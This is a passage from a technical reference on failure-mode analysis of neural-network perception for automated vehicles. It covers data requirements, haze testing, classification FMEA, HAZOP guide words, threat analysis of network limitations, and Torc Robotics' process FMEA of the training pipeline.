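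Hawkins's four criteria do not include independence, the requirement that no information leaks from the training data into the test data. Leaks make the test results less trustworthy. A typical violation is to put neighbouring frames of one video into both sets, so that the test partly measures how well the network remembers particular signs. The developers in Hawkins's use case set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing, but the use case does not mention keeping all images of the same physical sign together. It does require people outside the development team to create the final verification data, which reduces the risk of leaks. Abbaspour and colleagues found no evidence of independence in the documentation of two widely used driving datasets, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset.

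### The gaps in the data and their repairs

The example's data consist of about 52,000 camera images from German roads, with 43 classes of traffic sign. The car is meant for British roads. The developers checked the images against five data requirements:

| Criterion | Data requirement | What the developers found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera took them | Accepted them, because performance is comparable and resolution identical |
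| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | Some signs exist only in Germany | Removed the images with those signs |
| Accuracy | Each box encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Manual labelling is prone to error | Trained the labellers and checked random samples |
| Balance | Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of images | Few wildlife warnings, too many speed limits | Merged the wildlife classes and left out some speed limit images |
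| Completeness | The data cover every viable combination of the listed conditions | Too little heavy rain | Added synthetic images |

Some of these repairs are incomplete. Hawkins notes that representative images should also reflect where the camera sits on the car, but mounting position is not among the reasons given for accepting the German images. Removing German signs satisfies the relevance requirement as written, but does not add British signs that German roads lack, such as the give-way triangle with words on it. This matters little for stop signs, because both countries use the same red octagon.

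Partly hidden signs can be mislabelled. If a branch covers half a sign and the labeller draws a box around only the visible half, the network may learn to do the same, and software that estimates distance from the size of the box will place the sign too far away. A reviewer who checks a random sample of labels can easily miss this mistake. If the reviewer checks 300 labels and finds no errors, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But if only one sign in twenty is partly hidden, the sample contains about 15 such signs, and for those the same result only shows that the error rate is below about 18%. The reviewer would do better to sample partly hidden signs separately. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the network will score higher for repeating it.

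Completeness is the most demanding requirement. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three, which gives

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations

or about 30 images per combination. Paterson and colleagues want the listed conditions to appear in the data for every class. With 43 classes there are 74,304 cells to fill, more than the number of images. Some combinations are not viable, but even so real photographs are unlikely to cover the rest. The one shortage that Hawkins reports is in a single condition, heavy rain, and a dataset can have plenty of rain and plenty of damaged signs without a single damaged sign in the rain.

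The developers used simple mathematical models to add fog to images and generative AI to add rain and glare, and they checked samples of the generated images. Images with synthetic rain fill the cells, but a network trained on them may work on artificial streaks and still fail in real rain. The verification data also include artificially altered images. If the same tool produced both these and the training images, the test would not reveal the problem.

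The data requirements have a larger gap relating to the limit on false detections. All five concern the camera, the signs and the conditions around them. None requires images of things that resemble a stop sign, such as a round red advertisement, although Hawkins names advertising boards as a source of false detections. The five are only examples, and a full project would have more. But the developers found their gaps by checking the data against requirements they had already written, which cannot reveal a missing requirement. An analyst who starts from the false detection and asks what in the data could cause it would probably notice the omission.

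To save computing time, the developers started training with weights from a network for an autonomous truck. Gaps in that network's training data may still affect the new network, and an analysis of the German images alone would not reveal them.

### What the haze test measured

Hawkins considers fog particularly difficult for this car's camera. The stated aim is a network that spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. However, the test compares the network with the required score of 0.90, and the use case has no measurements of human drivers.

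The method comes from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. It blends each pixel with a uniform fog colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × fog colour

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it shows only fog. The selected network's limit of 0.5 corresponds to an equal mixture of image and fog.

Haze level can be roughly converted to visibility, V, which meteorologists define approximately as the distance at which 5% of the light from a source still gets through. In uniform fog, the share of light that gets through from a sign at distance d is therefore 0.05^(d/V). For a sign 80 metres away, half the light gets through, a haze level of 0.5, when visibility is about 350 metres. When visibility is 100 metres, only 9% gets through, a haze level of 0.91. In such fog the car would have to come within about 23 metres of the sign before the haze level fell to 0.5, and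 at 50 km/h it would reach the sign in less than two seconds. A network that passes the test at 0.5 therefore meets the 80-metre requirement only in fairly thin fog.

Paterson and colleagues call the plot an "illustrative example" in the 2025 paper. *DeepCert* was designed for classifiers, which name the object in an image, rather than detectors, which must also locate it. *DeepCert* tested six classifiers on small images of seven German speed limit signs. The most accurate classifier on clear images scored 98.8%, but once haze exceeded about 0.7, it fell behind another that had scored 98.4% on clear images. A team that chose by clear-weather accuracy would therefore have picked the weaker network for dense fog.

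Paterson and colleagues also found that haze affected some signs more than others, and that which signs it affected most depended on the network. Accuracy hardly fell for one speed limit because both of the best classifiers assigned a completely blank image to that class, so they scored well on it even when no sign was visible. Averaging accuracy over all classes would hide both effects.

### Three FMEA rows from the example

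The use case contains no clause 13 analysis, but it has enough material to start an FMEA. The following three rows are this reference's own illustration.

| Failure mode | Effect | Candidate cause in the data | Triggering condition | Existing control | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign missed | Car enters the junction without stopping | Too few real images of heavy rain | Heavy rain | Synthetic rain images | Miss rate in real heavy rain |
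| Stop sign reported where there is none | Car brakes suddenly and the car behind hits it | Too few images of objects that resemble stop signs | Red advertising board beside the road | Limit of 1% per frame | False detections per hour on roads without stop signs |
| Stop sign placed too far away | Car brakes too late | Boxes drawn around only the visible part of a sign | Branch in front of the sign | Training of labellers, random checks | Position error in metres for partly hidden signs |

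All three effects can injure people, so each row would have a severity of 10. The use case has no figures for rating occurrence. The last column could serve as a test plan, since each entry is a measurement that the combined score does not provide.

The entries in the cause column, like the shortage of umbrella pictures, are only candidates until the team tests them by retraining the network on different data. If the car misses a stop sign in heavy rain, drops on the lens could have blurred the sign so badly that no amount of training data would have helped. The car would then need a better way to clean the lens, or a rule to slow down in heavy rain.

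## Four ways to list the failure modes of a perception network

The stop sign detector's failure modes (a missed sign, an added sign and a misplaced sign) were easy to list because each followed from one of its three safety requirements. A network that reports many kinds of object, their speeds and the shape of the road can fail in far more ways, and a team that lists only the errors it thinks of will leave some out. Four published methods offer a more systematic start, building the list from the network's classes, from guide words, from the failure modes in the joint FMEA handbook, or from known weaknesses of neural networks.

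### Confusions between classes

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so an analyst can list every possible confusion. With n classes there are n × (n − 1), because the network can mistake each class for any of the others. *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving* (Salay, Angus and Czarnecki, 2019) introduced classification FMEA, in which each failure mode is a confusion, such as a pedestrian classified as a cyclist. The severity of a failure mode depends on what the car then does.

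They call the rating incurred severity. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) defines it as the difference between two worst cases, one for the action the car takes on the network's output and one for the action it would take if a reference system had perceived the scene. For an object of true class c that the network reports as class d, this is

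incurred severity = S(action for d, object is c) − S(action for c, object is c)

To calculate it, the analyst needs to know how the planning software treats each class and how much harm each action could do. Suppose the planner passes pedestrians at no more than 15 km/h and cyclists at up to 40 km/h. The team rates the worst collision at each speed on the scale of ISO 26262, which runs from 0 for no injuries to 3 for fatal ones, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). The row might then look like this:

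| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Pedestrian classified as cyclist |
| What the car does | Passes at 40 km/h instead of 15 km/h |
| Worst case with the wrong class | 3 |
| Worst case with the right class | 2 |
| Incurred severity | 3 − 2 = 1 |

If the planner treated both classes alike, the incurred severity would be 0. The rating therefore depends on both the network and the planner, and a software update that makes the car pass cyclists faster would change it even if the network stayed the same. A result of 0 means only that the confusion makes the situation no worse, not that the situation is safe. Because the severity classes are ordered labels rather than measured quantities, a step from 2 to 3 may add much more harm than a step from 0 to 1.

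Salay, Angus and Czarnecki's case study used Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which people have assigned a class to every pixel. With such labels, a missed pedestrian is also a confusion between classes, because the network assigns the person's pixels to another class, such as road. A detector that draws boxes assigns no class to an object it misses, so the analyst has to add "nothing reported" to the list to include the most dangerous error.

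Rating confusions by their consequences corrects a weakness in how developers usually train and test networks. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Bosch engineers Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues point out that mistaking a person for road is more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck, but the standard loss function for classification does not account for the difference. A network's average score can therefore improve while its most dangerous confusion becomes more common.

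Incurred severity leaves out how often a confusion happens. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) combines a severity rating with a measured probability for each confusion between traffic signs. Severity runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means minor adverse effects that are unlikely to lead to an accident. The researchers rated every possible confusion in two traffic sign datasets. The German dataset has 43 classes, which gives 43 × 42 = 1,806 ratings. They then estimated from experiments how likely the network is to mistake a sign of one class for each of the others.

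Those probabilities apply only after the car has met a sign of the first class, so they are not yet occurrence ratings. Suppose a network misreads one stop sign in 1,000 as a priority sign, and one 50 km/h sign in 1,000 as an 80 km/h sign. If the car passes twenty 50 km/h signs for every stop sign, the speed limit confusion happens twenty times as often. To rate occurrence, the team needs to know how common each sign is on the roads where customers will drive, which a balanced dataset can't show.

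The method also depends on the list of classes, which developers often copy from their dataset. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) instead derives classes from the law, from safety and from what perception needs. The legal categories are the minimum and apply to any object the car could encounter, including rare ones. The paper supports its classes by argument and calls for further work to establish whether they help with driving. Existing class lists do have gaps, however. Abrecht and colleagues note that many detection datasets lack electric scooters, so a detector would generally report their riders as pedestrians. If the analyst's class list also lacks scooter riders, the analysis has no row for this confusion, even though a planner that expects walking pace could badly misjudge where the rider will be two seconds later.

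### Guide words for what the car perceives

A table of confusions cannot record that a correctly classified car was placed at the wrong distance, or that a pedestrian was reported too late. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) covers such errors by adapting HAZOP. Molloy and McDermid went back to the eleven guide words for chemical plants because the existing version of HAZOP for software assumed simple data, such as single numbers. They added "intermittent" and dropped "before" and "after", because the order in which a car identifies objects did not matter for their purpose.

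| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | A relevant element is missing | A pedestrian behind another one at a crossing |
| More | Several elements too many | Joints in the concrete reported as taxiway lines |
| Less | Several elements too few | Only some of the lane markings reported |
| As well as | One element that does not exist | A cloud displayed as a crossing truck |
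| Part of | One element of the scene is missing | A pedestrian partly hidden by trees |
| Other than, instead | Wrong class | The moon reported as an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Wrong sign of a value | An approaching pedestrian reported as walking away |
| Early | Sooner than safe driving requires | Braking for a vehicle that is still far off |
| Late | Too late for safe driving | A person identified 1.2 seconds before impact |
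| Intermittent | Comes and goes, or changes class | A person whose class changes several times |

"No", "less" and "part of" all describe misses, and Molloy and McDermid accept that the list may get shorter with experience. The overlap does little harm, except that it takes a team time to write the same row twice.

The last two kinds of error occurred in the same crash. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. As a result, it predicted at one point that she would move along the turning lanes, not across the road. The same changes of class might have done less harm if the software had kept the record. An analyst can find the error using the guide word, but has to know the rest of the system to judge the consequences.

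For this reason the method needs a fairly complete design and a concrete scenario. Molloy and McDermid divide the car's task into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and examine the information that passes from understanding to deciding. The decision software has nothing else to check this information against. They call it a hazardous internal system state when the car's model of its surroundings or its own condition differs significantly from reality. The definition requires a significant difference because any such model is slightly late and inexact.

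The analyst starts with hazards already identified in the vehicle-level analysis and describes a scenario by its road type, weather limits, preconditions, and criteria for success and failure. The analyst then applies the guide words to each piece of information the driving function needs and records the deviation, hazard, situation, consequences, and causes. The last column lists safety requirements that would make the causes less likely or the consequences less serious.

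Molloy and McDermid tried this on a system that keeps a car in its lane. For lane centring with a camera, they examined six pieces of information and recorded 26 deviations, each on motorways, on other main roads and in towns. For cruise control with a radar, they examined four and recorded 20. One of the lane-centring rows reads, in shortened form:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Information | Predicted curvature of the lane |
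| Guide word | Less |
| Deviation | The bend ahead appears gentler than it is |
| Hazard | The car does not slow down enough and reaches its limits for cornering and steering |
| Consequence on a main road | It crosses into oncoming traffic or leaves the road |
| Causes | Malfunctioning camera; incorrect interpretation of camera data; value out of range; conflict with internal data |

The severity depends on the size of the error. A car travelling at speed v through a bend of radius r has a lateral acceleration of v²/r, and Molloy and McDermid give 3 m/s² as the limit in normal operation. Suppose the real radius is 100 metres and the car estimates 150. The highest speed it will allow is then √(3 × 150) ≈ 21 m/s, or 76 km/h, which in the real bend produces 450/100 = 4.5 m/s², 50% over the limit. With an estimate of 105 metres, the result would be 3.15 m/s², an excess a passenger would hardly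 notice. The guide word "less" covers both cases, so the requirement derived from the row has to state the largest acceptable error. Molloy and McDermid left the requirements out of the published tables and discuss only a few in the text.

The causes column is the weakest part. "Incorrect interpretation" of the sensor data appears in every lane-centring and cruise-control row, but it applies to almost any perception error and doesn't help developers decide whether to relabel images, record more driving on bends or change the network. Other entries, such as a malfunctioning camera or environmental factors that hide the lane markings, are more useful, but they concern the sensor and the scene rather than the network.

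The emergency-braking table also swaps two consequences. It lists braking too early as the result of overestimating the distance to the vehicle ahead, and braking too late as the result of underestimating it, when the reverse is true. The cruise-control table correctly gives getting too close as the result of an overestimate. A team that copied the emergency-braking rows would treat the error that can cause a collision as a nuisance to the driver. The word "late" does not appear in any of the 46 lane-centring and cruise-control deviations, although the paper itself uses the Tempe crash as an example of a late identification.

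Molloy and McDermid expect the objection that competent engineers would find all these problems anyway. They reply that cars with such malfunctions are already on the road. That is a good reason to analyse perception more carefully, but it doesn't show that a guide-word session would have found the malfunctions in time. When they published, they had begun a first trial on a small delivery robot in a university building. They also expected the tables to need another column for the operating mode, since a wrong relative speed has different consequences when the car is pulling away than when it is holding its speed.

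They hope manufacturers could eventually share much of the work. In civil aviation, engineers start from the known hazards of standard functions and add any that a new design introduces. The Airbus A380, for example, has steerable landing gear, so its engineers had to consider a landing with the wheels pointing the wrong way. Car manufacturers could similarly start from a common list for lane centring, and each would add rows for its own sensors and software.

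Researchers who simulate perception failures also need such a list. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses wrong orientation, size or velocity, a wrong traffic light state, a ghost obstacle, a missed obstacle, and a car that fails to locate itself on its map. The researchers built 100 scenarios by hand, each with at least one of these failures. They separate missed obstacles in the car's path from those outside it, so the failure mode itself includes some of the consequences. The map error is a useful addition because a team that thinks only about objects could overlook it. A car can place every object correctly relative to itself and still be wrong about which lane it is in.

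### The handbook's failure modes, sorted by type of output

Many car makers and suppliers already use the joint AIAG and VDA handbook, which lists seven ways a function can fail: no function, partial function, degraded function (a loss of performance over time), intermittent function, unintended function, exceeding function (operation above an acceptable threshold) and delayed function. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) adapts this list so that engineers can use the same terms for the brakes and the network.

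Campean and colleagues' main idea is to look at the type of variable that a function delivers. Distance in metres is continuous, so it can be slightly or greatly too large. A speed limit is categorical, because it takes one of a few fixed values. For categorical outputs, they drop the failure modes "degraded function" and "exceeding function", since any departure from the correct value is a wrong value, which they class as "partial function".

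They also add an eighth type, early function. Under the old list, one team might classify a correct speed limit that arrives too soon as an unintended function, while another chose intermittent function for a similar event. A separate type makes the tables more consistent and reminds engineers to consider the possibility. For a categorical output, the types then correspond to content and timing as follows:

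| Content | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No failure | Unintended or early function | No function or intermittent function |
| Wrong | Partial function | Unintended or early function | Unintended function |
| None | No function | No function | No function |

The entry for a correct value that arrives late is odd, because the handbook has a type called delayed function. Campean and colleagues explain that the delay could count as intermittent function if the system can compensate for it, and as no function if it is long. But they are uneasy about this, because engineers would be judging the effect while still naming the failure. Their solution is to define the target time and the grades of delay in the specification beforehand.

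The case study is a cruise control that reads speed limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. Drivers of cars that already have this feature complain of sudden hard braking when the car reads a limit that is too low, and of missed signs that leave the car speeding. Campean and colleagues analyze the system as a team would before choosing a design, and treat the sign recognition as a black box. Its outputs are the new speed limit and the distance to where it starts. They also consider processing time, because the system must finish one image before the next arrives.

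Each output gets its own list of failure modes. One of them, with an effect added for illustration, gives this row:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Report the next speed limit and the distance to it |
| Output | Distance, in metres |
| Failure mode | Exceeding function: the distance is too large |
| Other output | Speed limit correct |
| Effect | The car brakes too late and passes the sign too fast |

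Suppose the car is travelling at 80 km/h, the new limit is 50 km/h, and the cruise control slows gently at 1.5 m/s². The car needs about 100 metres to reach the new limit. If it overestimates the distance to the sign by 30 metres throughout, it starts braking 70 metres before the sign and passes it at about 61 km/h. A team could reverse this calculation to find the largest distance error that still lets the car pass the sign at an acceptable speed.

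The types are too coarse for the speed limit itself. Reading 30 as 120 and reading 120 as 30 both count as partial function, but the first error makes the car speed past a school and the second makes it brake hard on a motorway. The name "partial function" is also misleading, since the car receives a complete but wrong answer. A team would have to split this row into specific confusions, as in classification FMEA, before it could rate the severity.

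Campean and colleagues analyse the speed limit and the distance separately because the system can get one right and the other wrong. They add that if the failures depend on each other, the analysis must account for the correlation. Dependence seems likely with a neural network. A branch in front of the sign may hide a digit and also make the sign look smaller, and therefore farther away, making both outputs wrong.

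Another rule in the handbook is that the analyst treats a wrong input to a function as a failure of the preceding function, so a blurred image from a dirty camera is the camera's failure. But a camera that accurately records fog has worked correctly, and a network that then misses the sign has failed with a correct input. The handbook treats the environment as a "noise factor" acting on the function, so the analyst can naturally record fog there as a triggering condition.

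The case study does not cover effects, severity ratings or causes, which Campean and colleagues leave to the next step of the FMEA. The study shows that their types fit an AI function. They did not compare it with an analysis of the same feature by a team using the original seven types, so it is unknown whether the extended list would help engineers find more failures.

### Five limitations in a hazard and threat analysis

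Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, start from the network's weaknesses instead of its outputs. They use five limitations from earlier research:

- Lack of generalization: the network performs unreliably on scenes unlike its training data.
- Lack of efficiency: it needs so much computing power that its results may come late.
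- Lack of explainability: developers cannot follow how it arrives at an output.
- Lack of plausibility: it can be confident in something impossible, such as a pedestrian floating in the air.
- Lack of robustness: small changes to the input, including deliberate ones, can cause errors.

Each limitation goes through two analyses in parallel. The hazard analysis and risk assessment of ISO 26262 covers accidental harm. The threat analysis and risk assessment of ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, covers attacks. Both start from the same description of the system, here a camera-based perception module in a car with Level 3 automation or higher. The safety analyst then looks for malfunctions and rates their severity, exposure and controllability. The security analyst identifies what needs protection, describes how an attacker could compromise it, and rates the impact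 and feasibility of each attack. The safety analysis produces safety goals, and the security analysis produces decisions on whether to reduce or accept each risk.

| Limitation | Hazard | Threats and their risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The car misses objects in unfamiliar conditions and collides | Unfamiliar object: High. Shift in the data: High |
| Efficiency | The car brakes or steers too late | Rapid scene changes: Medium. Delayed outputs: Low |
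| Explainability | Developers overlook failure modes that then occur in operation | Misclassification that nobody can trace: Medium |
| Plausibility | False obstacles trigger wrong manoeuvres | Object that makes no sense in the scene: Medium |
| Robustness | Manipulated inputs lead to a crash or a missed detection | Crafted object: High. Poisoned training data: High. Sticker on a vehicle: High |

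The sticker threat is a good example of a full row. An attacker puts a specially designed sticker on a vehicle, and the network in the car behind reports an empty road. The impact is High because the cars may crash. Feasibility is Medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. The resulting risk is High. Pavlitska and colleagues propose reducing this risk by making the network more robust to physical changes and by adversarial training, which means training it on manipulated images.

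For safety, the three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the weakest requirements to D for the strictest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* describes a rule in which the analyst adds the ratings for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3). A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, so one point of controllability can change the level. A lower sum, or a zero for any of the three, gives no ASIL.

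Pavlitska and colleagues rate controllability 3, the worst value, for efficiency, explainability and robustness, but 2 for plausibility, because the driver can possibly regain control. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption of a Level 3 or Level 4 car. The 2018 paper on control design argues that from Level 3 upward the rating will generally rise to 3, because the person in the car may be unable to intervene. A rating of 3 would raise plausibility's ASIL by one level, unless its other ratings were too low for any ASIL. Their conclusion that implausible outputs have a relatively low safety impact may therefore depend on the driver watching the road.

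Some of the security ratings are also debatable. For the unfamiliar object, they rate feasibility Medium because such inputs are rare. Rarity matters for accidents, but an attacker can simply put a strange object on the road. They also set aside the training pipeline because the limitations do not directly affect it, yet one of their threats is an attacker who uploads manipulated images to the training data. They rate this attack as highly feasible because injection is easy. That would be true if the images were collected from the internet, but much less so if they were recorded by a manufacturer's own cars.

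The three specialists who assigned the risk levels acknowledge that these are subjective and rest on their own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. The ratings are best read as their view of what to examine first, with robustness and generalization at the top. The workflow's lasting value is that it analyses attacks separately, with ratings for impact and feasibility. Classification FMEA also considers adversarial attacks, in which someone manipulates the input to cause a wrong classification. An FMEA team can list "vehicle not detected" whether the cause is glare or a sticker, but an occurrence rating makes sense only for glare, because someone who has found a sticker that works can use it every day.

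### Wrong outputs and the weaknesses behind them

Classification FMEA, the York guide words and the extended handbook list all describe errors, meaning wrong outputs of a network or function. Pavlitska and colleagues start from insufficiencies, which they define as properties of the trained network that cause errors. In an FMEA of the network, an insufficiency such as poor robustness therefore belongs in the causes column.

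A team that entered "poor robustness" as a failure mode could not rate its severity, because the same weakness may make the network classify a bus as a truck or miss a pedestrian. The team might also enter some events in the table twice. If the network misses a pedestrian in unusually thick fog, one engineer could rightly blame generalization, because the training data had no such fog, and another could rightly blame robustness, because fog disturbs the image.

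Pavlitska and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their hazard descriptions restate the limitations as events, such as a failure to detect objects. Starting from limitations is a reasonable way to search for hazards. The problem arises only if the table lists the limitations themselves as failure modes.

A list of wrong outputs, by contrast, gives developers little idea of what to fix. Abrecht and colleagues argue that addressing output errors directly, if that is possible at all, is not enough, because very different conditions can lead to the same error and need different remedies. A network may miss a stop sign because someone has put a sticker on it, or because its design was not in the training data. Adversarial training may help with the sticker, but for the new design developers need new training images or a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs while the car is driving.

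Bosch's list of safety concerns connects the two kinds of description. Willers and colleagues published nine concerns in 2020, and Abrecht and colleagues reworked them into fourteen after discussions with other safety experts. They define a safety concern as the source of a functional insufficiency, so it comes first in the chain that leads to a wrong output. The fourteen concerns fall into four groups:

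| Group | Some of the concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | Nobody can fully specify the operational design domain; data cover only part of it; the world changes over time |
| Data | Test data leak into development; labels are poor; the data are biased or come from a different setting |
| Network | Training choices have side effects; confidence scores are unreliable; small input changes alter the output; nobody can follow how the network reaches its result |
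| Analysis and evaluation | The trained network differs from what developers intended; performance measures ignore safety |

These groups are more specific than the root cause classes in ISO/PAS 8800, and they include weaknesses in testing. Abrecht and colleagues assume a system without faults, so a broken camera or a flipped memory bit needs a separate analysis. Their list covers only perception networks that have no internal memory of earlier inputs, and it leaves out networks that give only a single label for a whole image.

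Despite the definition, some of the concerns do not make a network worse. Leaks from training data into test data inflate the test results, but they may not make the network more likely to miss a pedestrian. A performance measure that gives a distant pedestrian the same weight as one directly ahead does not change the network either. Abrecht and colleagues warn that such a measure may underestimate how safely the network performs, and that average scores can leave insufficiencies undiscovered. In an FMEA, these concerns belong with the detection controls, as reasons for a worse detection rating. Lack of explainability belongs there too, at least in part. Pavlitska and colleagues describe it as not directly hazardous, and its main effect is to make errors harder for developers to find and prove.

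With the concerns divided in this way, a team could combine the methods. Guide words or the handbook's types provide the failure modes, the planner's reaction determines the severity, and the Bosch list suggests causes and weak points in the tests. Three rows might look like this:

| Failure mode | What the car does | Triggering condition | Concern behind the error | Concern that could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
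| Stop sign missed | Enters the junction without stopping | Sticker on the sign | Small input changes alter the output | Performance measured only on ordinary images |
| Stop sign missed | Enters the junction without stopping | New sign design | Data cover only part of the operational design domain | Test images come from the same streets as training images |
| Pedestrian classified as cyclist | Passes too fast | Person pushing a bicycle | Few such people in the data | Accuracy averaged over all pedestrians |

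The two stop sign rows have the same failure mode, effect and severity, but they need separate occurrence ratings and remedies. The table must also allow for harmless errors. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes an unfamiliar sign for a different one when both require the car to stop. The output is wrong and the concern behind it is real, but the car behaves correctly. An analyst who looked only at the network would count this as a dangerous error, whereas classification FMEA would give it an incurred severity of zero.

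The Bosch list is based on specialists' experience, and Abrecht and colleagues give no figures on how often each concern leads to errors. Most of the concerns also apply to every perception network to some degree. A team could write "data cover only part of the operational design domain" in every row, which would be true but as unhelpful as "incorrect interpretation of camera data". An entry is useful only if it is specific enough to test by retraining, such as "no training images of the sign design introduced last year".

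To make the entries that specific, the team has to involve the people who made the decisions. Abrecht and colleagues grouped the concerns partly so that companies could assign them to the right engineers. The engineers who plan recording drives, manage the labels, train the network and test it often work in different departments. Many of the concerns trace back to a decision at one of these steps, such as where to record, how to draw a box around a half-hidden person, or which errors the loss function penalises most.

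## A process FMEA of the training pipeline at Torc Robotics

Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, uses a process FMEA whose rows are the steps of making a neural network. In April 2025, engineers at Torc and the testing company TÜV Rheinland published the method as the ML (machine learning) FMEA. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, treats the trained network as the output of a process and examines how each step could go wrong.

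One difficulty with an FMEA of the network itself is that the network's layers have no separate functions. Analysing the process avoids this because each step in building the network has its own function and can have a person responsible for it. In Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, an online presentation later in 2025, Schmitt summed up the idea by saying that a quality process should give a quality model.

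### Three sentences in a technical report

Schmitt and colleagues argue that the standards require safe machine learning without prescribing a technique for analysing the whole pipeline. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires developers to use "acceptable data" for training and testing. An annex to ISO 21448 calls for an analysis of the training process. They think neither standard gives a development team enough direction. They also found no published method that linked each pipeline step to its failure modes and known remedies.

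The paper lists ISO/PAS 8800 as still under development, although ISO had published it in December 2024. Its argument therefore does not account for the final clauses on dataset safety analysis and on techniques. Most of the argument still holds, because a team would need to do much more work to turn a list of suitable techniques into a table it can fill in.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety for all industries, has a three-sentence clause on process FMEA for training. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report's text unchanged. The clause gives the purpose as analysing and eliminating "possible sources of bias and limitation" in training before deployment, and mentions classification FMEA as an additional method. The clause before it recommends describing the elements of a system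 and finding the failure modes of each, for example with HAZOP guide words. Neither clause lists steps or failure modes, or provides a rating scale.

The ML FMEA supplies most of this. It treats the pipeline steps as the elements, applies guide words to them, and comes with a template that already contains failure modes, causes and controls. It also covers deployment and use on the road.

BSI still lists ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the original of the Indian text, as current. ISO/IEC is preparing a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, under the same title. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can set requirements. Part 1 will do so, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project entry, and DIN describes Part 2 as guidance. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*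 will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The scope statements for Parts 1 and 2 mention processes, methods and techniques only in general terms, so it is unclear whether the new text will go further on process FMEA.

### From data request to field feedback

Schmitt and colleagues list at least three failures for most of the eleven steps. The table gives one failure for each step and the control they propose for it.

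| Step | What happens | A possible failure | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team defines the problem and the data it needs | The requests are incomplete | Define the problem clearly |
| 2. Collect data | Vehicles and other sources supply raw data | The data do not match the request | Automate collection and monitor it |
| 3. Ingest data | Data from many sources go into one store | An intruder gains access | Encrypt data and restrict access |
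| 4. Validate data | The team looks for gaps and corrupt data | Anomalies go unnoticed | Search automatically for outliers and duplicates |
| 5. Preprocess data | Software cleans and scales the data | Wrong scaling distorts the data | Automate feature engineering |
| 6. Train model | Developers choose a type of model and train it | The model overfits | Use cross-validation |
| 7. Tune model | Developers adjust the training settings | The settings are poor | Search the settings systematically |
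| 8. Analyze model | Developers measure performance and study errors | They rely on one metric | Use several metrics |
| 9. Deploy model | Developers move the model to its intended hardware | They cannot undo a bad update | Allow a return to an earlier release |
| 10. Validate model | The team tests the model on unseen data | The test data derive from the training data | Collect independent test data |
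| 11. Analyze model feedback | The team follows performance in the field | Performance declines unnoticed | Monitor for changes in the data |

A model overfits when it learns details of its training images that do not carry over to new ones. Deployment is step 9 and validation is step 10. Schmitt explained at the online event that deployment here means moving the model from the cloud to a processor with less memory and computing power. Developers reshape the model to fit that processor, so they have a new model to validate before it goes into the field.

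Dividing the pipeline into steps helps most when a gap in the data could have arisen at more than one of them. Suppose the training images show nobody carrying an umbrella at night. Perhaps nobody requested such images (step 1), the drivers recorded only on dry evenings (step 2), or an automatic check discarded the few such images as outliers (step 4). An FMEA of the network would list the same cause in all three cases, "too few umbrella images", but the team would have to fix a different step in each.

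Two of the controls in the same example conflict. Schmitt and colleagues recommend collecting rare events in step 2 and detecting outliers in step 4, but a rare event can look very much like an outlier. A team that completes the table row by row could easily approve both controls without noticing that the second undoes the first.

### Collection, preprocessing and validation

The paper lists three failures for data collection. First, the data may be incomplete, and the control is to sample a wide variety of scenes, including rare ones. This mostly restates the aim, because it doesn't specify how many scenes are enough. Second, people may record something other than what the requester intended, and automation with monitoring is a sensible control. Third, collection may take so long that the data are out of date, for instance because the season has changed. The control is to specify constraints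 such as region, season, time of day or rain. These ensure that a request for snow produces images of snow, but not that the images arrive on time, so a deadline would be a better control.

The paper's advice on sensors is more concrete. One ingestion problem is a timing mismatch between camera, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A truck at 90 km/h covers 2.5 metres in a tenth of a second. If the lidar clock is off by a tenth of a second and the team uses lidar to position labels on camera images, a parked car's label could be 2.5 metres out of place. Schmitt and colleagues recommend time stamps, real-time synchronisation and cross-checks between sensors, all of which address this cause directly.

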